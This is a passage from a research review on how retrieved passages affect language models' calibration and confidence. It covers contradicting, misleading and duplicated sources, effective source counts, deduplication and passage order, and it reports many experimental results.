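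This seems to fit the inflation view better than neglect of the amount of evidence, since extra statements made an option more attractive than they should have. But the tests measured choices, not confidence. All the sets were also mostly favourable, so we can't tell whether the models chose the larger set because of its size or because they reacted too strongly to its favourable majority.

Step-by-step reasoning helped much less here than in the coin task. With it, the models still chose the smaller group 20 points less often than people did, and the smaller company 6 points less often. Adding up coin tosses leads to an estimate, but reasoning about a list of good and bad deeds doesn't require counting them.

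### From tosses to passages

Li and colleagues measured how much new evidence changes a model's estimate, which is different from the confidence the model states. A model could change its answer too easily and still state 95% confidence in it. The study did not test retrieval, but its results bear most directly on systems with several retrieval rounds. If earlier passages carry too little weight, the model will overreact to the last round, and if a summary of them carries too much, it will hardly react to that round at all.

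Passages differ from coin tosses in how much evidence each one provides. The model also often has an answer in memory before it reads any passages, whereas it knows nothing about an invented coin before it sees the tosses.

Two of the side experiments more closely resemble a prompt full of passages. In one, Li and colleagues divided the 64 tosses into labelled sessions and measured the weight from token probabilities. Going from one session to eight lowered the weight from 28 to 9 in Qwen3.8-27B but raised it from 11 to 17 in Llama-3.1-8B. Splitting the same evidence into pieces can therefore increase or reduce its influence, depending on the model.

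In the other, the model got a report, for example that the probability of heads is 75%, from a source with a stated record of accuracy. A passage is more like such a report than like a toss. The report gave no count to add to the new tosses, so each model had to choose a rule, and reasoning did not lead them all to the same one. After seeing new tosses, Qwen3.8-27B disregarded the report in 54% of its answers. Qwen3-32B most often worked out how likely the source was to be right, and Qwen3.5-122B most often weighted the report by the source's accuracy and combined it with the tosses.

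Other work on text has looked more at the quality of evidence than at its amount. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) reports that stronger written evidence significantly raised models' stated confidence, but that GPT-4o's token probabilities did not reliably track the credibility of the source. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) finds that a model's internal state can contain information about the grade of medical evidence that its stated judgment leaves out.

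Having the model write out a tally of its sources before answering might therefore help, though this is an inference from the coin results and none of these studies tested it on passages. The model would list which sources support each answer, which contradict it and which only repeat another source, and then give its confidence. For the Mother Love Bone question, the tally might show that the claim about Malfunkshun rests on a single article. Once that is in the prompt, the model's confidence can depend on it, as the coin estimates depended on the written counts.

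A tally would probably help less with sources than with coins, because no simple formula turns a number of sources into a probability. A high count could also make a model too confident, as the larger sets of statements seem to have done. If the tally counts ten copies of a press release as ten sources, the model's confidence will probably be wrong too, just as miscounted tosses led to wrong estimates.

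## Irrelevant, incomplete and contradictory passages

A retrieved passage may be irrelevant to the question, give only part of the answer, or support a wrong answer. These may affect a model's confidence very differently, but counting passages does not distinguish between them.

When Liu and colleagues gave four small models three passages from an ordinary Wikipedia search, every model's average ECE was above 0.4. To find out why, they then chose the passages themselves.

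### Two passages added to a supporting one

Two 8-billion-parameter models answered questions first with one supporting passage in the prompt, then with that passage and two others. The added passages were either passages unrelated to the question, distractors, or contradicting passages. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote them to be about as long as the supporting passage. The table averages the results over four question sets and the three possible positions of the supporting passage.

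| Passages in the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B, ECE | Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, ECE | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting passage alone | 0.09 | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.65 |
| With two unrelated passages | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.61 |
| With two distractors | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| With two contradicting passages | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

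The last three rows all have three passages, so the content of the added passages mattered far more than their number. Two useless passages raised ECE by 1 to 7 points, and two contradicting ones raised it by about 40. (Liu and colleagues describe the increases on two of the question sets as 31.6% and 35.1%. These are percentage points, since a relative increase of a third would take an ECE of 0.1 only to 0.13.)

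Average confidence was about the same with the contradicting passages as without them, so an increase in ECE of 40 points means that accuracy fell by roughly 40 points. AUROC was about 0.5, which means that the models' confidence was little or no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

On StrategyQA, AUROC fell to 0.33 for Llama and 0.38 for DeepSeek, below the 0.5 expected from chance, so wrong answers usually had higher confidence than right ones. Its yes-or-no questions have only one possible wrong answer, so the two contradicting passages always supported the same answer and outnumbered the one passage supporting the right answer.

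The unchanged confidence fits poorly with both views that predict overconfidence. If confidence followed the strength of the evidence, as in Griffin and Tversky's theory, the models should have been much less sure with two passages against one. Their confidence should have risen if any retrieved text inflated it. Confidence did rise when the added passages were unrelated or distractors, which fits the inflation view, but the effect on DeepSeek's ECE was too small to matter much.

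Llama also answered without any supporting passage. Its ECE was 0.78 with only contradicting passages, 0.26 with only distractors and 0.27 with only unrelated passages. The last two are about half the 0.54 it had with no passages. The prompts may have differed slightly, but unrelated passages can hardly have made the model more accurate, so its confidence must have fallen. Similarly, in the Minecraft experiment, models more often answered that they did not know after reading wiki pages that lacked the answer. Passages without an answer seem to inflate confidence when another passage supplies one, and to reduce it otherwise.

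### Three rules and a training method

Liu and colleagues propose three rules for how a model should respond. With P for the retrieved passages and ∅ for no passages, they are:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Conflict independence:} \quad & (\hat{a}, \hat{c}) \approx f(q, \varnothing) \ \text{ if passages contradict each other} \\
\text{Noise invariance:} \quad & f(q, P) \approx f(q, P \setminus P_{\text{unrelated}}) \\
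\text{Parametric fallback:} \quad & (\hat{a}, \hat{c}) \approx f(q, \varnothing) \ \text{ if no passage helps}
\end{aligned}
$$

Under noise invariance, removing the unrelated passages should change neither the model's answer nor its confidence. Under the other two rules, the model should answer from what it learned in training, as if it had retrieved nothing.

To teach these rules, Liu and colleagues had each model write 96,000 responses to HotpotQA questions, 16 per question. In each response, the model classified the passages, applied the rules, and gave an answer and a confidence. A program discarded responses that misjudged the passages or skipped the rules, then kept the response with the best Brier score for each question. After further filtering, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned each model on its remaining 1,945 examples.

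The table gives averages over the four models and four question sets, with prompts that mix supporting passages with the synthetic ones.

| | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Rules in the prompt, no training | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Training on answers and confidence only | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Training on the full responses | 0.30 | 0.73 |

Putting the rules in the prompt produced about half of the reduction in ECE but did not improve AUROC. Training on the same answers and confidence figures without the reasoning produced no improvement on average. The models apparently had to learn to judge the passages in writing before stating their confidence, much as the models in the coin task did better after writing out their counts.

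The training also improved calibration with live Wikipedia search. Average ECE fell from 0.46 to 0.32 with BM25 and from 0.49 to 0.30 with Contriever, though an ECE of 0.3 is still poor. Accuracy on the synthetic sets rose by one or two points for three models and fell by about five for Llama.

### A single misleading passage

The prompt's conflict rule applies only when at least two passages give an answer. If exactly one does, the model has to rely on that passage, even if it is wrong. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tested this situation on three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters.

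The test used 500 questions each from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, with five passages per question. In the supportive condition, all five were supporting passages. In the degraded condition, distractors replaced two of them. In the missing condition, all five were distractors. In the misleading condition, a program edited a supporting passage to give a wrong answer and placed it among four distractors. For example, one passage named Tami Lynn as the singer of a song, and the program changed the name to Anne Archer. The program could make a suitable edit for 532 of the 1,000 questions.

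| | Supportive | Degraded | Missing | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered, no instruction about abstaining | 92% | 91% | 6% | 58% |
| Answered, told to abstain if the passages were not enough | 79% | 79% | under 1% | 42% |
| ECE, told to abstain if the passages were not enough | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

The models almost never answered when the evidence was missing, but often answered when it was misleading. With the instruction to abstain, 63% of their answers in the misleading condition repeated the planted error and 3% were right. Asking the models to reason about the evidence first lowered the answer rate only from 42% to 38%.

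The degraded condition made little difference. Without the instruction, 57% of answers exactly matched the reference in the supportive condition and 55% in the degraded one. This offers only limited reassurance, because the degraded condition removed no evidence. Each question had only one or two supporting passages, which Setiawan repeated to fill the slots.

Setiawan concludes that misleading passages make models confident in their wrong answers, but the study does not report average confidence for each condition. The ECE figures can't substitute for those averages, because an abstention counts as correct in the missing and misleading conditions, and the models gave low confidence when they abstained. The ECE of 0.69 for missing evidence therefore mostly reflects low confidence in correct abstentions.

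Whether answering was a mistake is also debatable. The prompt instructed the models to use only the passages, and one passage answered the question, so the context was sufficient, though wrong. A model could have detected the error only from information learned in training or from awkwardness in the edited text.

When instructed to abstain, the models answered 63% of the misleading Natural Questions items but only 20% of those from HotpotQA. Setiawan suggests that the edit breaks the chain of facts that a HotpotQA question depends on. A simpler explanation may be that the evidence was incomplete as well as wrong, because HotpotQA questions need two supporting passages and the misleading condition seems to include only the edited one. The models may have abstained because a passage was missing, without detecting that the other was false.

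### Is memory a better guide when passages disagree?

The conflict rule tells a model to disregard passages that contradict each other, but some of them may still be good evidence. Suppose that only two answers are possible, A and B, and one passage supports each. Let r be the chance that a passage's source reports the truth. If the sources are independent, the odds after reading both passages are:

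$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{passages})}{P(B \mid \text{passages})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{r_A}{1-r_A} \times \frac{1-r_B}{r_B}$$

P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities the model would give from memory. If the sources are equally reliable, the last two factors cancel and the result depends only on memory, which agrees with the rule. If the source for A is right 90% of the time and the source for B 60%, the last two factors multiply to six. A model that considered A and B equally likely beforehand should then be 86% confident in A. It should have been 90% confident after reading the passage for A alone, so the weaker source should lower its confidence only slightly.

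The rule has greater drawbacks when a question has many possible answers. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the model has to name the home planet of Kang, an alien in *The Simpsons*. The supporting passage names Rigel VII, and two contradicting passages name Blargon-7 and Omicron Persei 8. Before training, Llama chose Omicron Persei 8 with 80% confidence. After training, it detected the conflict and answered "Xenon Prime" from memory with 10% confidence.

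The low confidence is appropriate, but the answer is worse than picking one of the three passages at random, which would be right a third of the time. A model that remembered that Omicron Persei 8 comes from a different cartoon, *Futurama*, could have rejected one passage and kept the other two.

Small models also tend to recall facts poorly. Without passages, Setiawan's three models correctly answered only 12% of the questions in the misleading condition, partly because they often abstained. When they answered from memory, their average confidence was 91%.

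Setiawan tried using the model's memory to check the passages. The model answered once with passages and once without, and the system abstained if the two answers differed and the model had at least 50% confidence in the one from memory. This cut the answer rate from 42% to 13% in the misleading condition and from 79% to 33% in the supportive condition. In the supportive condition, the system withheld half of the answers that would have been correct.

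In another version, a separate model checked whether any passage contradicted the answer the language model gave from memory. For Llama on Natural Questions, this check withheld 30.5% of the correct answers in the supportive condition. When Setiawan replaced the answer from memory with the true one, the check withheld only 1.1%. Most of the unnecessary abstention therefore came from errors in the language model's memory. Real systems don't have the true answer to compare with, but an independent second source might work better than a small model's memory.

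Liu and colleagues acknowledge that contradictory passages may contain the right answer and that the model's memory may be out of date. They defend the rule of ignoring such passages as a way to avoid confident mistakes, though one version of their reasoning lets the model express high uncertainty instead. They found that ECE falls when the trained model answers only the questions where several passages give an answer and the untrained model answers the rest. This shows that the training helped on those questions, but they did not test whether ignoring the passages works better than choosing the best-supported answer and lowering the confidence. For small models, the second policy looks more sensible because it keeps the evidence and still warns the reader.

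### Incomplete evidence

Incomplete evidence is harder to spot than a contradiction, because nothing in the prompt disagrees with the answer. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) collects examples from a realistic system. One question asked which of two defendants received the longer sentence. The retriever found both defendants' sentences, but the reranker dropped the passage about H. Price. Price had received eight years, but the system answered that G. Torres had the longer sentence, four years, and noted that the context did not mention Price's.

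Another question was how much a company raised in December 2018. The passages covered that year but did not mention fundraising, and the system replied that the company had raised nothing. In both cases, it treated a gap in the passages as a fact about the world. People made a similar mistake in the school-merger experiment.

Leung and colleagues did not measure confidence. Chhikara did, and found that models were worse calibrated when a supporting passage was still missing, despite instructions to lower their confidence in such cases.

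Distractors can do harm even when the evidence is complete. *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) gave a model every supporting passage for questions from MuSiQue and then added one distractor. Answer quality fell by 13.5% on questions that need three facts and by 14.4% on those that need four. A second distractor made the drop larger.

### Do larger models behave the same way?

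Results from small models may not apply to the strongest ones. On *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a general test of calibration, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had ECEs between 0.07 and 0.09. These figures can't be compared directly with those from Liu and colleagues, because the questions differ, but they suggest that the strongest models start out much better calibrated.

Larger models are still vulnerable to bad passages. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added either a random document or a distractor written to resemble the question. The table shows how this affected accuracy on MuSiQue questions.

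| | Nothing added | Random document | Distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.3% | 85.0% | 37.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.0% | 69.0% | 67.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.0% | 74.0% | 64.3% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest accuracy with nothing added and the lowest with the distractor. On another question set, MultiHop-RAG, DeepSeek-R1 did worse with a random document than with the distractor, so the more similar text is not always more harmful.

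Lee and colleagues also found that token probabilities became less certain as they added up to ten distractors. In the small models, by contrast, stated confidence rose. But the token measure averages the ten most uncertain tokens in an output, and similar distractors made the models reason for longer. If the measure includes the reasoning, longer outputs would score as more uncertain simply because they have more tokens to choose from.

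Two other studies found similar results. In *URAG* (2026), adding ten irrelevant documents to ten retrieved ones reduced accuracy and certainty on two of three tasks for most systems. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) examined questions that three larger open models answered correctly both with and without documents. Relevant documents significantly raised the token probabilities of the answers in seven of twelve comparisons. Token probabilities may therefore respond to the content of passages in ways that a model's written confidence does not, but nobody has compared the two on the same large model and the same passages.

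The closest test of contradictions on a larger model used only 100 questions, all about common misconceptions. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, Yigit-Sert (2026) gave GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B three passages for each question. When all three came from Wikipedia, GPT-4o abandoned 38% of the answers it had got right without retrieval. This rose to 42% with one wrong passage, 46% with two and 57% with three. For Llama, the figures were 42%, 48%, 58% and 56%. The high rates with only Wikipedia passages suggest that many of those passages did not contain the answer. Yigit-Sert assumed that they did but did not verify it.

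Yigit-Sert also rated the wording of wrong answers from 0 for hedged to 2 for definite. For both models, the average was 1.6 points higher for errors made with three wrong passages than for errors made with the Wikipedia passages. That is nearly the difference between hedging every error and stating every error as fact. The ratings cover only a few dozen answers per model, and they compare answers to different questions. But they fit the results from Llama without supporting passages, where useless text left the model fairly cautious and false text made it extremely overconfident.

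GPT-4o answered 74 of the 100 questions correctly from memory alone, compared with Llama's 49, so the conflict rule would hurt its performance less, though the rule would still fail on recent events.

Newer and larger models also have trouble judging when evidence is too flawed to support an answer. *RefusalBench* (2025) tested more than 30 models on passages with defects such as ambiguity and contradiction. On tasks with several documents, even the leading models were right less than half of the time about whether to refuse. Some answered far too readily, and others refused far too often.

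## Diverse sources and repeated sources

Ten retrieved passages can all be relevant and agree, yet provide little evidence because they repeat the same source. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, ran a duplicate detector on 200,000 English news articles and found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of them. The true share is probably higher, because the sample left out most of the collection. In the 150 pairs they labelled, the usual reasons for the copying were a shared news-agency story, a shared owner or syndication.

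### Three copies of a 70% source

Suppose a question has a yes-or-no answer, both equally likely beforehand, and a source that is right 70% of the time answers yes. That justifies 70% confidence. If k independent sources, each right with probability p, all answer yes, the justified confidence is:

$$P(\text{yes} \mid k \text{ sources answer yes}) = \frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

Suppose a question has two equally likely answers, and three independent sources, each right 70% of the time, agree on one. The probability that they are right is 0.343/(0.343 + 0.027) = 93%. Independent here means that, given the right answer, a mistake by one source makes a mistake by another no more likely. Three copies of one source justify only 70% confidence, because the second and third would repeat the first whether it was right or wrong. A model that treated the copies as independent would be 93% confident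 but right only 70% of the time, and with ten copies it would be almost certain but no more accurate.

The text of two reports does not show whether they are independent or one is a copy of the other. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) considers two identical reports, each from a source that is right 70% of the time. The right confidence is 70% if one report is a copy and 84.5% if they are independent. Any rule that uses only the reports gives the same confidence in both cases, so it is wrong by at least 7 percentage points in one of them.

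### The effective number of sources

Most sources are neither copies nor fully independent. Two reporters may interview different witnesses but rely on the same police statement. To see what such sources are worth, suppose that k of them estimate the same quantity, that each estimate has an error with variance v, and that the errors of any two have correlation r. The variance of their average is:

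$$\text{Var} = \frac{v\,[1 + (k-1)\,r]}{k}$$

The average of n independent sources would have variance v/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of sources:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

With r = 0.5, ten sources are equivalent to 10/5.5 = 1.8 independent ones. As k grows, this number approaches 1/r, so any number of these sources is equivalent to fewer than 2 independent ones. With r = 0.1, ten sources are equivalent to 5.3 independent ones, and the limit is 10.

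The formula comes from survey sampling, and Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler applied it to dependent sources of information in 1985. It gives the exact value of the evidence only if the errors are normally distributed around zero, all sources are equally accurate and every pair has the same correlation. If the correlations differ, using their average in the formula still gives the right variance for a simple average of the estimates, but an average that gives more weight to the less redundant sources can be more precise. The formula also requires a value for r, which retrieved passages don't supply.

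The numbers are somewhat different for yes-or-no reports. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) uses a model in which a source forms a view that may be wrong, and each of its reports may misstate that view. The table applies their method to three agreeing reports from one source, each right 70% of the time.

| Correlation between reports | Effective number by the formula | Exact effective number | Justified confidence |
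|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 93% |
| 0.3 | 1.88 | 1.67 | 81% |
| 0.6 | 1.36 | 1.26 | 74% |
| 1 (copies) | 1 | 1 | 70% |

Bara measured the harm from ignoring the correlation. A small language model read memos about fictional companies and estimated their revenue, and a formula that assumed independence combined the estimates into a range that should contain the true figure 95% of the time. The range contained it 94% of the time with one estimate, but only 26% of the time with 32 estimates from the same memo, because the range had become far too narrow. With 16 estimates from 16 different memos, the figure was 93%. The model also tended to repeat its misreadings, with a correlation of about 0.72 between its errors on the same memo. Several agents that run on the same model and read the same document are therefore close to a single source.

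A model's memory may not be independent of the retrieved passages either, since the model may have been trained on the same web pages. Kawada and Kellis (2026) report in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* that models adopt another system's error more often when it matches a wrong answer they already find plausible.

### Conflicting passages in an early retrieval model

Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, varied the share of passages that supported an answer. Their main model, Fusion-in-Decoder, read 100 Wikipedia passages per question, and on Natural Questions about 17 of these contained the correct answer. For questions the model had answered correctly, the researchers replaced the answer in some of those passages with another of the same type, such as a different year.

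When Chen and colleagues replaced the answer in a random half of the passages, the model kept the original answer 52% of the time and switched to the replacement 25% of the time. On TriviaQA, the figures were 59% and 15%. They conclude that the model used its memory to choose between the two answers. The model also relied on a few passages and largely ignored the rest. Changing the top-ranked quarter of the passages changed about 30% of the answers, compared with 8% for a random quarter.

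On Natural Questions, confidence hardly responded to the conflict. The token probability of the correct answer fell in 48% of cases when a quarter of the passages were changed and in 52% when all of them were, so it was about as likely to rise as to fall, even when passages no longer supported the answer at all. On TriviaQA, it fell more often, in 62% and 74% of cases respectively.

Chen and colleagues then trained a separate program, a calibrator, to withhold answers when passages conflicted. Training on swapped answers raised its accuracy on that kind of conflict from 13% to 99%, but it reached only 14% on ambiguous questions with more than one valid answer and 29% on passages from Wikipedia versions of different years. Training on all three kinds of conflict gave accuracies of 98%, 54% and 73%, respectively. The calibrator therefore needed examples of each kind, and it still handled the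 realistic ones less well.

Those models are now obsolete, but the small models that Liu and colleagues tested in 2026 were also about as confident with contradicting passages in the prompt as without them.

### Copies and rewordings

Metales and colleagues tested the effect of repetition alone. They showed four models false claims about invented people, each backed by one or more reports from invented news outlets, and asked whether each claim was true. The table gives the percentage of 80 false claims that each model accepted.

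| | One report | Three copies | Ten copies | Three different wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 71 | 44 | 34 |
| phi4 14B | 21 | 90 | 50 | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 85 | 100 |

Two more copies of the first report add no evidence, yet they made Llama and phi4 far more likely to accept the claim. Gemini 2.5 Pro's increase from one report to three copies could be due to chance, but it accepted every claim that came in three different wordings. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly every claim after one report, so repetition had little room to raise its acceptance rate. The drop at ten copies in the two smaller models is harder to explain. Prompt length can't be the reason in phi4, which accepted 93% of the claims when the three copies came with seven unrelated reports.

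The study did not collect confidence figures, but in one version the models could answer that they were unsure. Phi4 accepted 33% of the false claims when it saw one report, and was unsure about the rest, but accepted 96% when it saw three copies of it. The models accepted true and false claims about invented people at similar rates, so the copies made them more decisive but not more accurate.

This is good evidence for the inflation view. One report and three copies of it are equally one-sided, so a model that responded only to the strength of evidence would respond to both in the same way.

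In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) compared the persuasiveness of different documents with that of rewordings of a single document. Four models answered yes-or-no questions on controversial topics and then read up to ten documents that opposed their answer. Different documents changed the answer in 63% to 68% of cases, and rewordings did so in 70% to 77%. For Llama-3.1-70B, different documents were more persuasive when the model read only one or two, and rewordings were more persuasive when it read more.

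That comparison may not be entirely fair. The dataset averages fewer than five documents per side, so the different documents could run out while the rewordings continued. The questions also have no agreed answers, so the experiment measures persuasion rather than calibration.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, distinguish repetition from a real majority of sources. They find that prompting models to consider credibility and repetition weakens the effect of repetition but doesn't remove it. They measure which source a model prefers, not how confident the model is.

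People make the same mistake. According to Bara's summary, Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann found in experiments published in 2019 that people systematically neglect correlation and double count information from a common source. In the same year, Sami Yousif, Rosie Aboody and Frank Keil described an "illusion of consensus", in which people fail to distinguish agreement among separate sources from many secondary reports of one source. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) applies the idea to people who take advice from an AI and treat its answer as independent of their own judgment. For example, someone who has read a press release may feel that a chatbot has confirmed it when the chatbot retrieved the same release.

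### Telling the model about shared sources

The strongest models can account for shared sources when given the necessary numbers. Shao and colleagues gave models six reports, three from each of two sources, and told them how accurate the reports were and how strongly reports from the same source were correlated. The exact probability could therefore be calculated in each case. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave probabilities within 0.1 percentage points of it in all but 3 of 5,952 cases.

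Weaker models were less reliable. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave three copies of one report the weight of about 2.9 independent reports. If the source is right 65% of the time, this would mean about 86% confidence where 65% is justified. Two open models, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma-3-27B, gave three copies even more weight than three independent reports deserve. GPT-6 Luna had the opposite problem and often just repeated the starting probability.

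Telling the model to count each source once is correct when the reports are copies, and in that case it lowered Haiku's expected Brier score by 0.030. When the reports were independent, the same instruction made the model discard good evidence and raised the expected Brier scores of Opus and GPT-6.1 Sol by 0.044, a third of the lowest possible score of 0.133. A milder note said that copies add nothing but that different reports from one source may add something. It did almost no harm to any of the four commercial models, but it helped Haiku much less with copies.

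Metales and colleagues also found that a model can overcorrect. When a note said that the three copies came from one wire story, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected all the false claims and all the true ones about invented people. It had accepted 64% of the false claims after a single report with no note. Learning that two more reports are copies is no reason to doubt the first. Llama and phi4 did not respond significantly to the note.

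Retrieved passages rarely come with this information. When Shao and colleagues described the correlation in words instead of giving its exact value, Opus matched the exact answer in 32% of cases and GPT-6.1 Sol in 44%. No model could have matched it consistently without the numbers, but even the verbal description is more information than a list of search results provides.

### Removing copies before the model reads them

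A system can also remove copies before they reach the model. Metales and colleagues looked for copied news articles by comparing five-word sequences. This method found 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that a language model had rewritten, so they also checked how many of the names, dates and figures in a later article were missing from an earlier one. This second test caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged 1 of 100 independent reports.

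However, it recognised only 17% of real articles that shared a source with another article. Journalists who work from a press release usually add details, which makes their articles look independent. Bara had a similar result with a system that grouped similarly worded reports. Changing the wording altered the number of groups by about 1.4 on average, while a fourfold change in the number of underlying sources altered it by only 0.04.

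Imperfect detection can still help. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into 15,084 real news articles and used both detectors to show phi4 only one report from each group of copies. The share of false claims phi4 accepted fell from about 60% to 9% for copies and 14% for rewrites. The share of true claims it accepted also fell, by 2.4 percentage points. When the rewrites contained invented details, the share of false claims it accepted fell only to 34%.

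### Scoring each document separately

In July 2026, Li, Khondaker and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, proposed judging each document's support for the answer separately. The method first asks the model whether a document contains enough information to answer the question, and uses the probability of "yes" as a score. As the model writes its answer, the method adds a second score for how clearly that document alone points to one next token. At each step, it selects the documents with the highest and lowest total scores, s, and adjusts the model's raw scores for the possible next tokens, z:

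$$z = z_{\text{all}} + \epsilon\,(z_{\text{best}} - z_{\text{worst}}), \qquad \epsilon = \min(1,\; s_{\text{best}} - s_{\text{worst}})$$

Here z_all uses all the documents together, z_best uses only the best one, and z_worst uses only the worst. Tokens become more likely if they score higher with the best document than with the worst.

Li, Khondaker and colleagues tested the method on questions about fictional companies, where one document had the current answer and the others were outdated, false or irrelevant. With five documents, the method raised accuracy from 11.4% to 16.7% for Qwen3.5-2B and from 17.8% to 21.5% for Qwen3.5-9B. It still helped with ten documents, but accuracy fell to 12.2% and 13.0% because none of the extra documents had the current answer. On ordinary question sets, the gains were often below one point.

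The paper reports only accuracy, so it does not show whether the adjusted probabilities are better calibrated. The method also does not account for copied documents. A false document can contain enough information to answer the question, and ten copies would all get high scores.

### The price of variety

*How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues, 2026) seems to make a strong case for variety. The study used questions about fictional events, so that models had to find the answers in the documents. It compared copies of one document, rewordings of it and documents from different genres. The table shows accuracy in percent, based on 551 questions in the last column and 1,900 in the others.

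| | One document | Five copies | Five rewordings | Five genres | Encyclopedia article alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 53.2 | 52.5 | 56.7 | 77.2 | 70.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 69.6 | 66.3 | 67.3 | 86.9 | 84.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.6 | 72.1 | 71.6 | 87.8 | 84.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 68.9 | 68.2 | 67.7 | 80.1 | 82.4 |

Copies and rewordings barely changed accuracy, but documents from five genres raised it by 11 to 24 points. Ross and colleagues did not measure confidence. If copies also make these models more confident, as the experiment with invented people suggests, their calibration would get worse. With five genres, the gain in accuracy could justify a considerable rise in confidence.

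Ross and colleagues attribute the improvement to genre diversity itself, but the last column suggests another explanation. Models answered far more accurately from encyclopedia articles than from social media posts, and every five-genre set includes an encyclopedia article. For the 3- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, that article alone gives most of the improvement. Gemma appears to do slightly better with it alone than with all five documents. Requiring a retriever to return varied genres could therefore make Gemma's answers worse.

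Selecting for variety could do more harm in a live search, which can return irrelevant passages. Ross and colleagues used only documents from which GPT-4o could produce the right answer. A system that selects for variety ranks a passage lower if it resembles one already chosen, so it may skip a second good passage in favour of an irrelevant one, which can sharply reduce accuracy, even in large models.

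The accuracy of sources matters as well as their independence. If three independent sources that are each right 60% of the time agree, they justify 77% confidence, less than a single source that is right 90% of the time. But if the 90% source is already in the prompt, a copy of it adds nothing, while an independent 60% source that agrees raises the justified confidence to 93%. Varied sources are therefore most useful when they replace copies, and they do harm when they displace the best source.

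## The order of the passages

A prompt is a single stretch of text, so a system that has chosen its passages still has to put them in some order. If that order carries no information, it should not affect the model's confidence. For two passages, d₁ and d₂, probability theory gives the same result whichever comes first:

$$P(d_1 \mid \text{right})\, P(d_2 \mid \text{right}, d_1) = P(d_2 \mid \text{right})\, P(d_1 \mid \text{right}, d_2)$$

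The same equation holds if the answer is wrong, so the odds don't depend on the order either. This is true even if the passages aren't independent. If one is a copy of the other, for example, whichever comes second adds no evidence. So when reordering the passages changes a model's confidence, at least one of the two confidence levels must not correctly reflect the evidence.

The order of the passages sometimes carries information. Many systems list passages from the best match to the worst, and if a model has been given this information, it can reasonably treat the first passage as more likely to be relevant than the fifth. Order by date can also matter, since a later report may correct an earlier one. Shuffling removes this information, so it is a fair test only if each passage's text includes its rank or date, or if neither matters to the question.

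### Order effects in people

People do not meet this standard. In *Order Effects in Belief Updating* (1992), the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn modelled a person who adjusts a belief S, between 0 and 1, after each item of evidence. With s for the item's strength, from −1 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly in favour), the new belief is:

$$S_{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} S + \beta\,(1-S)\,s & \text{if the item supports the belief} \\ S + \alpha\,S\,s & \text{if it counts against it} \end{cases}$$

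The constants α and β are the person's sensitivity to opposing and supporting evidence. An opposing item lowers a strong belief more than a weak one, so the order matters. Suppose both constants are 1, the belief starts at 0.5, and there is a supporting item of strength 0.5 and an opposing item of strength −0.5. If the supporting item comes first, the belief rises to 0.75 and then falls to 0.375. If the opposing item comes first, the belief falls to 0.25 and then rises to 0.625.

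This is a recency effect, in which the latest item counts most. The model predicts it for short series of mixed evidence when people revise their belief after every item. In long series, people become less sensitive to new items as evidence accumulates, so the early items count most (a primacy effect). The model also predicts primacy for short series of simple items when people judge only at the end.

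An agent that states its confidence after each retrieval round resembles a person who revises a judgment after every item, while a model that gets all its passages in one prompt resembles a person who judges at the end. The comparison is loose because a model can reread every passage each time it answers. Still, the open models in the coin experiment by Li and colleagues usually showed a recency effect, giving the old tosses listed too little weight relative to new ones.

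### Position and accuracy

Most research on how the position of information in a prompt affects language models has measured accuracy. The best-known result is from *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2024), which reported that models use information at the beginning or end of a prompt and tend to overlook information in the middle.

In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) checked how much a passage's position matters in practice. They tested four models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, first in a controlled setting. Qwen2.5-7B received one supporting passage and four weak distractors, which rarely lead a model to answer. Its accuracy was 80.8% with the supporting passage first, 79.0% with it second and 82.7% with it last. Across all the models, position changed accuracy by at most about 5 percentage points.

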